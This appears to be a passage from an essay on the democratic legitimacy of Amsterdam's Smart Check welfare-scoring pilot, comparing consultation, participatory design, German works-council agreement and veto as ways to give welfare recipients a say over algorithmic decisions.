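Democratic authorisation does not require people to agree. Stone and Mittelstadt's main objection to power is that it lets some people decide for others, which makes them unequal. They put less weight on the loss of freedom, since anyone who lives with others must accept some restrictions. If everyone has equal influence over a decision, those who lose have still taken part as equals. The result may be unfair or inefficient, which Stone and Mittelstadt do not deny.

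Stone and Mittelstadt answer three practical objections. One is that elected representatives have more influence than voters, and avoiding this would seem to require an impossible number of referendums. They follow the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argues that representatives should depend on voters. Voters should choose them in fair elections, know which policies they plan to carry out, and be able to contest their decisions afterwards. Amsterdam held a municipal election in March 2022, the same month as the Participation Council's letter, but voters could hardly judge the parties on Smart Check because the city council did not learn about the pilot for another year.

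A second objection is that ordinary people cannot make technical decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt could reply that we should accept poorer decisions for the sake of legitimate power, but they recognise that few companies would do so. Instead, they point to insurance, where legislators authorise companies, set capital requirements and forbid discrimination, but let the companies set individual premiums. Similarly, a city council could decide whether to profile welfare applicants and which facts the model may not use, then let data scientists build it.

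The division is less clear than the insurance example suggests. The score of 0.56 determined how many people faced investigation, even though it looks like a technical setting. The fairness measure determined which groups' wrongful investigations the team tried to reduce. Politicians can vote on either question without understanding the model's mathematics, provided that someone tells them how many people each option would affect.

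The third objection is that real democracies are unequal, because wealthier and better-informed people have more influence. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy is a matter of degree. Some procedures are too unequal to confer any, but an imperfect one can still confer some. This reply is reasonable, though legitimacy will often be lowest for people on welfare, who have the least money and time for politics.

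On this theory, the clearest failure in Amsterdam was that officials gave the elected council no vote, not that they overrode an advisory group. Officials could answer that the city already had legal authority to check applications, but a statistical model gave it a new way to decide whom to suspect, much as scoring software can give a bank a new power over applicants.

### Can the city consent for its welfare recipients?

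At the end of 2024, about 35,000 of Amsterdam's more than 900,000 residents were on welfare. Even if every resident had equal influence, welfare recipients would lose any vote in which most other residents disagreed with them. Calling such a vote their consent would be misleading, because a majority who will never be investigated would be accepting the risk on their behalf.

Taxpayers have an interest too, since they fund the benefits. The €2.4 million that the city hoped to save comes to less than €3 a year for each resident, while a wrongly flagged applicant may have an inspector visit her home. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have influence in proportion to what they have at stake. This would give recipients more weight than their numbers alone would, without excluding taxpayers. But someone must first decide how to compare €3 with a home visit,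 and taxpayers and applicants will probably disagree about that.

Giving the vote to recipients alone would not solve the problem. Smart Check screened new applications, so it would affect people who had never claimed welfare and had no obvious place on a council of recipients and advocates. A majority of recipients could also outvote a minority. Suppose there are 700 applicants without children and 300 parents, and caseworkers wrongly investigate 5% of each group, or 50 people in total. If a new model led to wrongful investigations of 14 non-parents and 21 parents, the total would fall to 35. A majority might approve the model even though the rate for parents would rise from 5% to 7%.

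A majority can't consent to that increase on the parents' behalf just because it outnumbers them. Anti-discrimination law can forbid the worst cases, and a voting rule could require a majority within each group that stands to lose. But there are many possible groups. De Zwart warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and unfair to migrant women, or only to migrant women in certain postcodes. If every such group could block changes, the city would never change anything, even a biased caseworker process that nobody on welfare had approved either.

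### From advice to a veto

Groups can have very different amounts of power over a system, and the difference is clearest when they say no.

| Form of collective say | What the group can do | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, as in Amsterdam | Give advice | The city may go ahead |
| Participatory design, as in WeBuildAI | Shape how the system decides | The organisation may use another design |
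| Works council agreement, as in Germany | Withhold agreement to software that monitors staff | A conciliation committee decides |
| Legislative approval, as Green proposes | Allow, limit or forbid the system | The agency may not use it |
| Veto | Block the system | The refusal is final |

Participatory design can give people real influence over details. For WeBuildAI (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared possible destinations for a donation or wrote their own rules, and the researchers used these to model each person's preferences. For each new donation, every model ranked the organisations. The Borda count, a voting rule, then gave an organisation more points the higher it ranked and added up the points, with the staff's models carrying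 the most weight.

Participants generally found this approach fair. In tests on past donations, the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than human dispatchers had, without much loss of efficiency. Amsterdam could have used a similar method to choose a fairness measure. But a recipient who thinks the city should not score applicants at all could not express this by ranking ways of scoring them.

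Designers may also invite the wrong people. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held workshops about software that recommends loan requests to lenders on the charity platform Kiva. All nine participants were Kiva employees. The researchers chose employees because they understand the trade-offs and will make the decisions. Some worked closely with borrowers' local lending partners or with donors and could describe their concerns. This is a sensible way to find measures that the staff will use, but it does not give any of Kiva's 6 million borrowers a say.

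German works councils, which employees elect, have much more power. An employer may not introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance until the works council agrees. If they cannot agree, either side can turn to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side, a neutral chair and the power to make a binding decision. The employer therefore cannot introduce the software over the council's objection unless the committee approves it.

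### If Smart Check had worked

Caseworkers flag about 70 people in 1,000, and at least half of them have done nothing wrong. If Smart Check had flagged only 50 and found the same 35 faulty applications, it would have spared 20 honest people an investigation. In that case, if only harm reduction mattered, the Participation Council should have had no veto, because using it would have caused those 20 people to be investigated.

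The council has a stronger claim under the consent justification. Recipients cannot go to another welfare office, and governments using algorithms had recently made false accusations against people like them. But the 20 honest applicants are also subject to the decisions, and some would have preferred the model. A group that faces enforcement also has an interest in weak enforcement, which is why drivers do not get a veto over speed cameras. The council's members were not asking the city to stop checking applications, but a permanent veto would have let them block the checks.

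The city therefore probably did not owe the Participation Council a veto over a model that worked, but it owed the council more than three meetings. Something like the German arrangement would have been fairer. The city could not have used the model on real applicants until recipients' representatives agreed or an independent committee had heard both sides. The committee might have allowed the early test, in which a flag had no consequences, and required the elected council to vote before the pilot.

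One vote in advance would not have been enough, because Amsterdam's model looked fair until the city used it on live applications. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that people can really determine discrimination only after it has occurred. Any approval should therefore cover only a limited trial, with a second vote once the results are known.

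### Participation that lends approval

The Participation Council had some influence, since the city removed variables it had criticised. But the city later made that influence sound like support. Openresearch.amsterdam's 2024 article *Slimme Check* credits the council with "valuable input" on the model's design and use. The same words appear in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, which present the project to other civil servants as an example of a citizen panel. Neither the guidelines nor the city's register entry mentions that the council had called for the project to end.

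A group can avoid giving approval by refusing to take part, and the council stopped engaging after six months. But the city discovered the first model's bias in May 2022, two months after the letter, so the council, which spoke for recipients, had no part in deciding how to correct it.

The elected city council abolished the advisory council on 24 January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. Until a new system was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent recipients. The published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) does not mention Smart Check, and the two may be unconnected. But the abolition shows how little independence the advisory council had, because the government it advised could dissolve it.

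Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, explains why this kind of consultation may fail even to achieve its own aims. He argues that when people judge legitimacy, they look for rules made in institutions they already recognise, reasons in a form they understand, and a credible way to challenge the result. In his view, good procedures cannot replace "public authorship" of the rules.

A city that wants honest participation could tell people at the start what will happen if they refuse. This would be a small change for Amsterdam, which already asks staff in its guidelines to be clear about the scope of participation. The city could also publish any objection, with its answer, beside the system's description in the register. It might still overrule welfare recipients, but people reading about Smart Check would not think the recipients had agreed to it.
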